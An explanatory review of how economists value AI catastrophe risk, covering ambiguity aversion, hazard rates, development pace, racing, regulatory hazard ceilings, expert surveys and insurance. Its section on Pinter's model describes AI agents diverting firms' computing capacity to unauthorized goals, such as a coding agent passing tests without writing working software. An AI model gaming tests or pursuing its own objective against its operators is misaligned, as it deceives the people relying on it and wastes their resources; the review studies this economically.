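Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, separate from the dislike of risk. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even if they could choose the winning color. One common model calculates expected utility under each possible probability, then applies a second curve to the results before averaging them, so that worse results get more weight. In the two middle cases in the table, this second curve has the same form as the utility function, with coefficients of 10 and 50 in place of γ.

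Weitzman suggested that his theorem might make a separate assumption of ambiguity aversion unnecessary, because people who maximize expected utility already dread an unknown spread of outcomes. That is true when uncertainty about the spread makes deep losses more likely on average, but not when the uncertainty is about whether the risk is 0.1 or 10 percent. In that case, expected utility depends only on the average risk and includes no penalty for the uncertainty itself. Whether a government should add one is a matter of judgment. Ambiguity aversion allows for the possibility that the weights on the two figures are badly wrong, but it can also lead people to abandon a plan when they learn something they had already allowed for.

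Choosing for the worst plausible case means ignoring the weights and picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This avoids deciding how credible each analysis is, but the result then depends on which analyses count as plausible. Suppose a third analysis puts the risk at 50 percent and deserves a weight of only 1 in 100. Including it would raise the payment from 19 to 20 percent of consumption for someone who averages the analyses, and from 31 to 69 percent for someone who looks only at the worst case.

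The rules can also disagree about whether to accept AI. If the benefits justified a risk of up to 7 percent, a society that averaged or had moderate ambiguity aversion would accept AI. A society that had very strong ambiguity aversion or looked only at the worst case would refuse it.

### When caution becomes extreme

The choice of rule matters less for cheap measures. In the example with two analyses, a measure that removed a tenth of the danger would be worth 0.045 percent of consumption a year at the lower probability and 4.7 percent at the higher one. Such a measure is worth buying under every rule in the table if it costs less than 0.045 percent, or about $13 billion a year if applied to American GDP, and under none of them if it costs more than 4.7 percent. Between those figures, the decision depends on the weights or on the attitude to ambiguity.

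For losses of output, Nordhaus's draft suggests a practical test, using building rules near an earthquake fault as an example. Planners first calculate a safe building distance from the fault, considering only earthquakes that happen at least once a century. They then add the once-in-a-thousand-years earthquake, the once-in-ten-thousand-years one and so on. If the distance soon settles at, say, 150 meters, ordinary expected utility gives usable advice. If it keeps growing, the answer depends on where the planners stop. For Barro and Jin's disasters, the sum settles quickly under their best estimate if γ = 3, but may never settle if γ = 4.

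If the loss from extinction has a limit, expected utility always gives an answer, and a tiny probability doesn't necessarily lead to extreme caution. With Weitzman's formula and λ = 1,000, a risk of 1 in a million justifies giving up only 0.1 percent of one year's consumption. The share approaches 100 percent when the probability multiplied by λ is much larger than 1. The answer then depends largely on the limit, so economists should show results for several limits.

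Worst-case choice works best when evidence limits the range of plausible probabilities and at least one option is safe across that range. It gives little help when every option could end in catastrophe. Weitzman raised this problem for climate policy, where nuclear power and deliberate cooling of the planet carry their own risks of extreme harm. Developing AI could cause extinction, but holding back could leave humanity without a defense against an engineered pandemic. If both worst cases are extinction, a rule based only on the worst outcome gives no reason to prefer either option, even if extinction is a thousand times more likely under one than the other.

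## How does the cost change when the danger depends on what people and firms do?

Most of the calculations so far treat the probability of catastrophe as fixed and estimate what people would pay to remove it. With AI, the probability also depends on how fast companies develop the technology, how much computing capacity they install and how much safety research they do. Models that include these choices can show when slowing down reduces the danger, and why companies may create more danger than society would choose.

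### From a hazard rate to a total probability

A hazard rate is the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe during that period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe that year is about 11 percent, slightly less than 12 percent, because the hazard in later months only applies if the catastrophe has not already happened.

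The gap between the two numbers widens as the risk grows. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, so measures that halved the hazard at every date would lower the probability to 50 percent rather than 37.5 percent.

Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the annual hazard falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. If the hazard stays at 0.1 percent a year, catastrophe is eventually certain. If it starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century, the sum is 0.14, and humanity has an 87 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

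### Danger from time and danger from progress

Nuclear weapons are dangerous for as long as they exist, so their risk builds up with time. Other dangers come from the advance itself, as when a company trains an AI model whose properties nobody yet knows. People face that danger once, whether they reach it this year or in ten years. For a world that moves through several stages of technology, the cumulative hazard is

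H = sum of (yearly hazard at each stage × years spent there) + sum of (hazard of each advance)

Faster progress lowers the total risk that builds up over time at each stage, because society spends fewer years there. It doesn't change the total risk from the advances themselves if each advance is equally dangerous at any pace.

Suppose that at the normal pace it takes 20 years to get through a dangerous period and reach safety. Existing technology brings a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, and each of ten risky experiments along the way brings a hazard of 1 percent. In the last column, the hazard of each experiment rises in proportion to the pace.

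| Pace | Hazard from time | Hazard from experiments | Total probability | Total probability if haste adds danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.20 | 0.10 | 26% | 22% |
| Normal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% | 18% |
| Double | 0.05 | 0.10 | 14% | 22% |
| Four times | 0.025 | 0.10 | 12% | 35% |

Slowing down always raises the total risk when haste adds no danger, but when haste does add danger, the normal pace is the safest. Stopping for good avoids the experiments, but the hazard of 0.5 percent a year continues. After 40 years the cumulative hazard reaches 0.20, the same as for the whole journey at the normal pace, and it keeps rising.

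*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, slowing down reduces consumption and also makes catastrophe more likely. Jones's 2024 model gives different results because people in it face no risk of extinction once they switch AI off.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes the new version of the paper on the case where hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, faster growth makes the experiments riskier overall, but the safest growth rate is still above zero if existing technology poses any risk. Slowing down reduces the danger when growth is faster than the safest rate, and nobody knows whether AI development is above or below that rate, so the post goes too far in concluding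 that caution should never mean slowing down.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about whether a catastrophe ever happens, but when it happens also matters. Someone with 40 years left to live loses far more from a 10 percent risk of extinction this year than from the same risk in 39 years. Delaying a dangerous experiment therefore has some value for people alive today, even if the delay doesn't make the experiment safer.

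The case for speed also assumes that safety measures speed up along with everything else. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give a counterexample in which safety improves with the calendar, whatever happens to the rest of technology. The hazard in year t is proportional to

(1 + t)^k / (1 + t)²

The numerator is the danger from technology, which grows faster when k is higher, and the denominator is the effect of safety measures. If the hazard starts at 2 percent a year, the total probability of catastrophe is 4 percent when k is 0.5 and 18 percent when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, catastrophe is certain. This comparison of danger with safety is close to what people who want to slow AI down have in mind. Gan cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that slower gains in capability could give safety research an extra year or two.

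### Growing rich enough to be careful

Society can also use its growing wealth to buy safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, technology of level A allows people to consume up to A, but they can choose to consume only a share x of it. The hazard is proportional to

A^a × x^b

where b is greater than both a and 1. Suppose that a is 1 and b is 2. If technology doubles and people still consume all they can, the hazard doubles. If they hold consumption at its old level instead, x falls to a half and so does the hazard. They can also choose something in between, with 41 percent more consumption and the same hazard as before.

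Poor societies accept the new danger because they badly need the consumption. As in Jones's 2024 model, people value safety more as they get richer, so the best policy eventually reduces the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists find in pollution.

Survival is possible only if γ is above 1, because otherwise the hazard doesn't fall fast enough. With γ at 2 and the same a and b, each doubling of technology eventually lowers the hazard by about 21 percent and raises consumption by about 26 percent. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year when these rates begin to apply, the total risk of catastrophe from then on is about 14 percent if technology grows at 2 percent a year and about 10 percent if it grows at 3 percent. The lower hazard requires giving up most of the possible growth in consumption,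 since after ten doublings people consume about ten times as much as before instead of about a thousand times.

This argument holds only if a government weighs consumption against safety for everyone and can enforce its choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough. Such a failure is quite possible for AI, since the companies that choose the pace of development bear only a small part of the harm.

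### Waiting to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for slow adoption without assuming risk aversion. Each sector of their economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new one may turn out to be harmful, and a sector that has switched may be unable to go back. Every year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe. If people initially think there is a 50 percent chance that it is harmful, and a harmful technology causes a disaster at a rate of 10 percent a year, that probability falls to 27 percent after ten years without a disaster and 12 percent after twenty.

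When the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch once

Q_N − Q_O > p × r × s × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the yearly outputs of the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, p is the probability that the new technology is harmful, r is the yearly rate at which a harmful technology causes a disaster, and s is the chance of being stuck with it. The bracket is the lasting loss to a stuck sector, which loses the old technology's output and suffers damage equal to d times the new technology's output.

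Suppose the new technology already produces 50 percent more than the old, which grows at 1 percent a year. A disaster would do damage worth 1.5 times the new technology's output, the chance of being stuck is a half, and the discount rate is 5 percent. If the new technology grows at 3 percent a year, the sector should wait about 11 years. The wait rises to about 15 years if it grows at 4 percent, and to about 34 years at 4.9 percent.

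Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the counterintuitive result that a better technology justifies a longer wait. First, a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Second, when growth is close to the discount rate, most of the benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay gives up relatively little. The result therefore depends on damage growing with the technology forever, which fits a lasting loss of control better than a single accident.

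Sectors where a disaster would do less damage should switch to AI first. Firms switch too early because they ignore much of the damage to others, and they may switch in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI that spreads disinformation. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, a government can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely.

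Waiting adds no danger in this model because the old technology is harmless. If society already faced dangers that the new technology could reduce, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work, it should wait less. The model also assumes that people learn as fast by waiting as by using the technology.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. Using a technology reveals its dangers but may be irreversible, while waiting is safer but delays the benefits. The paper shows that when the regulator doesn't know how a firm learns, the best guaranteed result comes from capping how quickly the firm can scale up and revising the cap as evidence comes in. Here the regulator is choosing for the worst case, and this gives a usable answer because a firm that goes slower than the cap does society no harm on average.

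### Racing to deploy

Developers may refuse to wait even if they would all be better off waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing to deploy a powerful AI. Suppose the winner gains 10, deployment has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each developer loses 100, and the rival is about to deploy. A developer that waits loses 20 on average. If it deploys first, it loses only 12 on average, because the risk is the same but it has an 80 percent chance of winning the prize. Raising each developer's loss from the catastrophe to 1,000 makes both options worse by 180, so it still deploys. Each developer counts only its own loss, although the two together lose twice as much. Tan finds large enough legal liability, or an agreement to share the prize, would remove the incentive to race. The argument assumes the rival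 will deploy anyway. If holding back might persuade the rival to do the same, the size of the catastrophe can change the developer's choice.

### When AI agents divert a firm's capacity

Firms can also create a shared danger without meaning to deploy anything unsafe. In Pinter's *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which use part of it for something the owners don't want. For example, a coding agent might try to pass tests without writing software that works. The agent's objective includes both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorized task.

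The more capacity all agents divert in total, X, the likelier a loss that hits every firm. Its probability is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ (xi) measures how dangerous diversion is. If the loss destroys a share L of output, then

expected output = output before the loss × (1 − qL)

Diversion therefore lowers expected output twice, since less capacity goes into production and people are less likely to keep what they produce.

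Falling wages limit diversion. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to productive work. The shared risk weakens this effect because, as the loss becomes more likely, firms expect to keep less of their profit, while the agent's score on the unauthorized task doesn't change. Diversion therefore becomes relatively more attractive.

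If the effect of the risk is strong enough, the same economy can have very different outcomes. In one of Pinter's examples, ξ is 5 and the loss is 99 percent of output. The last column shows the share of consumption that people with γ = 1 would give up to eliminate the diversion and the danger it creates, given the capacity already installed.

| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss | Probability of the loss | Expected output | Welfare cost |
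|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 14% | 86% | 48% |
| 35% | 92% | 83% | 17% | 98% |
| 87% | 66% | 99% | 1.5% | 99% |

Output is a percentage of what the economy would produce with no diversion. If agents expect little diversion, the loss is unlikely and useful work pays, so they divert little, but if they expect a lot, they divert a lot because useful work hardly pays. A third outcome, between these two, is unstable because a small change in expectations moves the economy toward one of them.

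Pinter chose these values to illustrate the mechanism. When he tried to find realistic values by asking AI models, the results were much milder. Even so, the first row shows that production figures capture little of the cost, because output is only 1 percent below its potential until the loss happens.

### Too much AI investment, or too little

Each firm in the model is too small to affect wages or the shared risk, so it ignores both when it decides how much AI capacity to install. But when all firms install more, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more capacity. This makes the shared loss more likely, which leads to further diversion. In a one-sector example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when the best amount for society is 0.86. A small coordinated cut in capacity would make people better off in any one-sector economy of this kind where agents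 divert some capacity and the feedback from risk is not too strong.

With two sectors, firms can install too little AI capacity in one of them. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes devices that need it. More AI capacity in devices makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. AI agents in the software sector then earn more from useful work and divert less of their capacity. In Pinter's example, agents in one sector divert 61 percent of their capacity and agents in the other divert only 0.25 percent. An extra unit of capacity in the first sector raises total diversion by 0.63 units, while an extra unit in the second lowers it by 0.02. Society would gain if firms invested less in the first sector and more in the second.

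Most of the gain from expanding the second sector comes from better use of AI in production, and only about 6 percent comes from lower risk. The result holds in 25 of the 27 combinations of values that Pinter tests, but it disappears if customers can easily replace one good with the other. A small charge on AI capacity makes people better off if it applies to the first sector and worse off if it applies to the second. Applying the same small charge to both sectors helps in all 27 combinations, so a government that can't tell them apart could still do some good.

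Firms can also pay to check their agents' work. If all firms check more, agents do more useful work, but wages rise and partly undo the effect, so extra checking doesn't always make people better off. Moving a little money from AI capacity to checking does help, because diversion falls while output stays about the same. Jones's estimate of what society should spend on AI safety doesn't account for prices responding in this way.

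These are all losses of output. Nobody dies in the model, and the agents' goals never change, so the results apply to economic damage from misaligned AI, not to extinction.

### A ceiling on the monthly hazard

Gan asks whether a regulator can make two promises about AI development at once. The first is that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will not exceed a set limit. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. His approach does not put a price on the catastrophe.

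In his scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at almost everything. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent each.

Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, the same unknown that limited Jones's estimate. Without any safety research, the danger of just operating the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. In the scenario, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if all computing capacity goes to safety research. The work therefore takes at least 17 months, which fits within the 30 months available (18 plus the 12 of allowed delay).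 If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as in the scenario, the regulator could not keep both promises under any policy.

Gan proposes that companies devote all their capacity to safety research for 12 months and then develop AI along the original path, a year late. By then their capacity has quadrupled, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half. If the rest goes to safety research, the policy fulfils both promises as long as that research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the scenario. At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

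The cost falls if the regulator can be more confident about safety research. In the last two rows of the table, safety research is as productive as in the scenario.

| Policy | Probability of catastrophe | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | none | none |
| 12 months of safety research first, at the minimum productivity | 8% | 13% | 100% |
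| Same policy, at the scenario's productivity | 2% | 13% | 100% |
| Cheapest policy at the scenario's productivity, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% | 52% |

How companies slow down also matters. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting the capacity for developing new models to 7.7 percent would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because companies would spend longer with each dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the start would instead lower it by nearly 5 points. Waiting is fairly safe with the first models, and capacity keeps growing during the pause, so companies later get through the dangerous stages faster. This benefit could disappear if moving faster made those stages more dangerous.

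The ceiling on the hazard does not by itself keep the total risk low. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's policy has a far lower total risk because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. A limit on the cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly.

All these probabilities depend on the scenario's inputs. The 75 percent, the 18 months and the year of allowed delay are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the productivity of safety research to match another of the group's judgments. The 8 percent is therefore what his policy would achieve if those judgments were right.

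### What is lost by not putting a price on risk

Gan reports catastrophe risk and lost services side by side without converting one into the other, so he does not have to choose a value of life, a γ or a weight for future people. This also suits the catastrophe he studies, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which need not kill everyone and has no established price.

The drawback is that his figures can't show how strict the ceiling should be. He sets it at the level that uses up exactly the year of allowed delay under one simple way of enforcing it, so the level is based on the lead over a rival rather than on weighing safety against services. The figures also can't show whether the last two policies in the table differ enough to matter. The more cautious one deprives customers of another 9 percent of five years of services and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 8 to 2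 percent.

Even a rough conversion helps with that choice. If the catastrophe killed everyone, and the rest of a person's life were worth 180 years of consumption, as in Jones's calculation, removing 6 percentage points of risk would be worth about 11 years of consumption per person. The extra caution would cost less than half a year's consumption, even if people consumed only AI services. If the full-speed risk were 5 percent instead of 75, the hazards would shrink in proportion and the benefit would be about 0.4 years of consumption, still far more than the cost if AI services are a small part of consumption.

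Keeping the two numbers separate also overstates the economic cost of safety. Gan calculates the 13 percent as if customers were sure to receive the services. If a catastrophe would end AI services, customers could expect at most about 30 percent of the full-speed value over five years with companies going ahead at full speed, and about 80 percent under his policy.

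## Where do the probabilities and loss figures come from?

Like Gan, other economists who model AI catastrophes take their probabilities from outside their models. There are no past cases to count, so they use expert surveys, insurers' estimates for hypothetical disasters, market prices and, most recently, answers from AI models.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the survey behind the "5 or 10 percent" that Jones cites. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 answered. Each respondent gave a probability for "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, and answered one of three versions of a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Three of the four medians were 5 percent and the other was 10 percent.

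The 10 percent came from the version that asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. The general version covered those disasters and others, so its median should have been at least as high, but it was 5 percent. Different people answered the two versions, and most people give round numbers, so a few different answers can move a median from 5 to 10. The difference has a large effect on a welfare estimate. With the utility function used earlier, a person with 40 years left would give up 18 percent of her consumption to remove an immediate 5 percent risk, and 31 percent to remove a 10 percent risk.

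Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to the effective altruism movement, whose critics say that speculative dangers distract from present harms. Worried researchers might have been more likely to respond, but AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that people who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5 percent. This is a good reply to the charge of bias, but it is weak evidence that 5 percent is right. People who have studied the question and people who have hardly considered it may both be using the number to mean "unlikely, but possible". AI Impacts itself advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

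Economists also have to check which event a probability refers to. Jones's model uses the chance that everyone dies, but the survey's question included permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Using the answer as a probability of death overstates deaths by an unknown amount.

A median also hides disagreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10 percent. Suppose six of ten experts put the risk at 1 percent and the other four put it at 30 percent. The median is 1 percent, but the average is 12.6 percent, and an expected utility calculation should use the average if all ten deserve equal weight. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for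 about half of the variation in their forecasts about AI, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

The 2023 survey is also old for a fast-moving subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date by which researchers expected AI to match human abilities moved from 2061 in an earlier survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It also lists framing, anchoring and the selection of respondents as persistent weaknesses of such surveys.

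More recent reports show growing concern but don't supply a better probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the public alarm in September 2026 when millions of people learned that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or much higher. These are the views of individuals, and people with alarming views attract more attention. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the most advanced development. A researcher could favor that policy whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

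### Forecasts of defined events

A forecast is easier to use if it defines the loss and sets a date. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In this method, people answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities.

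The study counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does comparable harm to something like democracy. At $10 million per life, a million deaths amount to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of American GDP, whereas Barro and Ursua's disasters start at 10 percent. So the 21.5 percent figure can't be used as the probability of a disaster in Barro's sense.

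The 24 figures can't be added up either, because the categories overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI, for example, could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent, but that calculation doesn't hold for overlapping categories. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

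The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets a much higher threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. In May and June 2026, the institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause such a catastrophe, assuming either slow progress, with AI as a capable assistant by 2030, or rapid progress, with AI that matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

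| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarizes this as a fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. With rapid progress, the figures imply a hazard rate of about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and half that afterward. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's risk of such a catastrophe to AI under rapid progress, and about 30 percent under slow progress.

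A catastrophe of this kind might kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all of it. If it has a 10 percent chance of happening, each person's risk of dying in it is between 1 and 10 percent. If that risk is treated as immediate, a 1 percent risk justifies giving up about 4 percent of consumption, and a 10 percent risk justifies giving up about 31 percent. To narrow that range, economists would need a forecast of the number of deaths, not just of whether the total passes a threshold.

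The same forecasters also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and 35 percent among members of the public. The experts gave such a disaster at most a one-in-four chance by 2031, while the Delphi panel gave almost as high a chance to a single kind of risk with a far higher threshold for deaths. The two groups were asked about somewhat different harms, but the gap is too large for an economist to use one panel's estimates without also testing the other's.

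Even careful forecasters can misreport the answers they collect. The discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records a correction to its results on the speed of progress. The institute first presented the answers as probabilities, but the question had asked people to predict how a panel would later judge what had happened. The predicted split of the panel can differ greatly from the probability of an outcome. Someone certain that progress will fall on the border between "moderate" and "rapid" would expect the panel to split evenly, but would not think there is a 50 percent chance of rapid progress.

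### What economists expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the views of 69 leading economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 14 percent chance to a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms all software engineers and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

Combining the 14 percent chance of rapid progress with the experts' forecasts gives roughly a 3 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, if every other outcome carries only the risk associated with slow progress. If rapid progress had a 50 percent chance, the result would be 6 percent. Murphy and colleagues found that most of their experts' forecasts imply much slower progress than the heads of AI companies predict when they warn of imminent superintelligence. Anyone who believes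 those warnings would put the chance of rapid progress far above 14 percent.

The economists forecast much slower growth than the models assume. Even in the rapid scenario, their median forecast is for the American economy to grow 3.5 percent a year in 2050, compared with 2.5 percent in their overall forecast. Growiec and Prettner assume 30 percent after an AI takeover. In Jones's model of permanent adoption with γ = 2, raising growth from 2.5 to 3.5 percent would justify an immediate extinction risk of only 1.2 percent. The economists' 80 percent range in the rapid scenario is 1 to 7 percent, and even 7 percent growth would justify a risk of only 3.3 percent. With log utility, growth of 3.5 percent would justify a risk of about 6 percent. These calculations leave out gains in health, which matter more than growth in Jones's model when γ is 2.

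Some of the economists mentioned extinction, war or social collapse when explaining their GDP growth forecasts, but the forecasts do not show how much weight they gave these outcomes. The median forecast would barely change if a few of them expected the economy to disappear.

Economists also worry about overvalued stocks and the scale of AI investment. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column from a University of Chicago center that polls prominent economists, mentions the extinction debate but concentrates on these more familiar dangers. It quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will rise from 1.8 percent of American GDP in 2026 to 2.8 percent in 2028. If all of this investment stopped, the direct loss would be under 3 percent of GDP, far too small to count as a rare disaster. The damage would be larger if a financial crisis followed, since Jordà and colleagues found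 consumption 7 percent lower ten years after recessions with financial crises.

### Pricing imagined disasters

Surveys ask about broad categories, so two people who both say 5 percent may have different disasters in mind. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes describing particular disasters in detail and asking insurance underwriters to price them.

The idea comes from an exercise the US government requires of insurers under its terrorism insurance program. One year's scenario described a car bomb at a named corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specified 100 pounds of TNT, the amount of radioactive cesium and the direction of the wind. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' injuries. No such attack had happened, but an insurer could look up which buildings and employees it covered in the affected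 area.

Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version. A terrorist uses an AI system to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces five vials in a borrowed laboratory and spreads the substance through twenty New York subway cars on a winter morning. Five thousand people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. In their procedure:

1. One group writes the scenario, including the decisions that could have prevented the disaster.
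2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The organizers combine these estimates with data on real events and publish the result.
4. The writers produce another scenario, and the process repeats.

For each kind of disaster, the expected loss is

expected loss per year = events per year × average loss per event

Suppose the underwriters think a scenario would happen once in 500 years and cost $200 billion, which is an expected loss of $400 million a year. An analyst who looks only at past events would leave this scenario out unless she thought of it herself. If she has a 30 percent chance of thinking of it, she underestimates the expected loss by $280 million a year on average. Carpenter and colleagues show that she also underestimates how widely losses can vary.

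The gain in accuracy depends on the underwriters being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that they cancel out, so the total is less precise but not biased. Nobody can check this assumption for disasters that have never happened, and underwriters with the same training may make the same mistakes. A vivid story may also seem more likely than it is, because each added detail makes it more convincing but less probable. Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart guards against some of these problems, but the underwriters still have no experience of the event.

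The method also assumes that the average loss is finite. That is reasonable for an attack on a subway, but for the worst outcomes it assumes away the problem Weitzman raised. The method leaves out slow losses, such as a gradual decline in people's control over institutions, and any disaster nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that studying many scenarios could make analysts too confident that they have covered everything.

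*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) calls on the federal government to run an exercise like the Atlanta terrorism exercise for the most severe AI risks. This looks practical, since the government and insurers already do something similar every year. But the Atlanta exercise estimated only what the attack would cost. Copying it directly would improve the loss figures but leave the probabilities, which are less reliable than the loss figures in most models of AI, as uncertain as before.

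Insurers' losses are also smaller than the welfare cost. For injured workers in Atlanta, the exercise counted only medical expenses. If one in ten of the exposed subway riders died, the deaths alone would be a loss of about $7 billion, using the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. An economist would have to add the deaths, the uninsured damage and the cost of risk to the insurers' figures.

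### What insurers will not cover

Insurers don't set premiums for the worst AI losses, so insurance gives no market estimate of that risk. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning that it falls under ordinary policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't account for it. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies as they notice this exposure.

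Part of the difficulty is that claims data goes out of date. Insurers normally start by offering a little cover, then use the claims to set better prices. But the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims come from much weaker systems. Trout and colleagues suggest basing prices partly on tests of the AI systems, much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks.

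A harder problem is that many customers could suffer a loss at once. Suppose that 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, an insurer can expect to pay $100 million and will almost never pay more than $130 million. If all the firms rely on one AI model that has a 1 percent chance of failing, the expected payment is still $100 million, but in a year when the model fails, the insurer owes $10 billion, which is 100 years of premiums if customers pay only the expected loss. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, so Trout and colleagues advise insurers for now to exclude losses caused by a failure at one of these suppliers.

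They think insurers could offer a company billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates. For weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI, they propose other arrangements, such as a fund jointly owned by AI developers, bonds whose buyers lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government guarantees. None of these could cover extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim.

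Insurers may exclude a very unlikely risk because they can't estimate it or would go bankrupt paying for it, so an exclusion doesn't mean they think the danger is high. When they do set a price, it includes a charge for bearing the risk. In Pindyck and Wang's model, insurance against large losses costs nearly twice the expected payment.

Insurers' refusal to provide cover can add to the damage. Trout and colleagues note that construction stalled and airlines stopped flying when insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown and insurers pulled out. A loss estimate that counts only the direct damage could therefore be too low by a factor of ten or more.

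### What interest rates can show

Investors risk their own money on the future, so economists have looked for signs of AI risk in financial markets. In the standard model, leaving out ordinary uncertainty, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

r = ρ + h + γ × g

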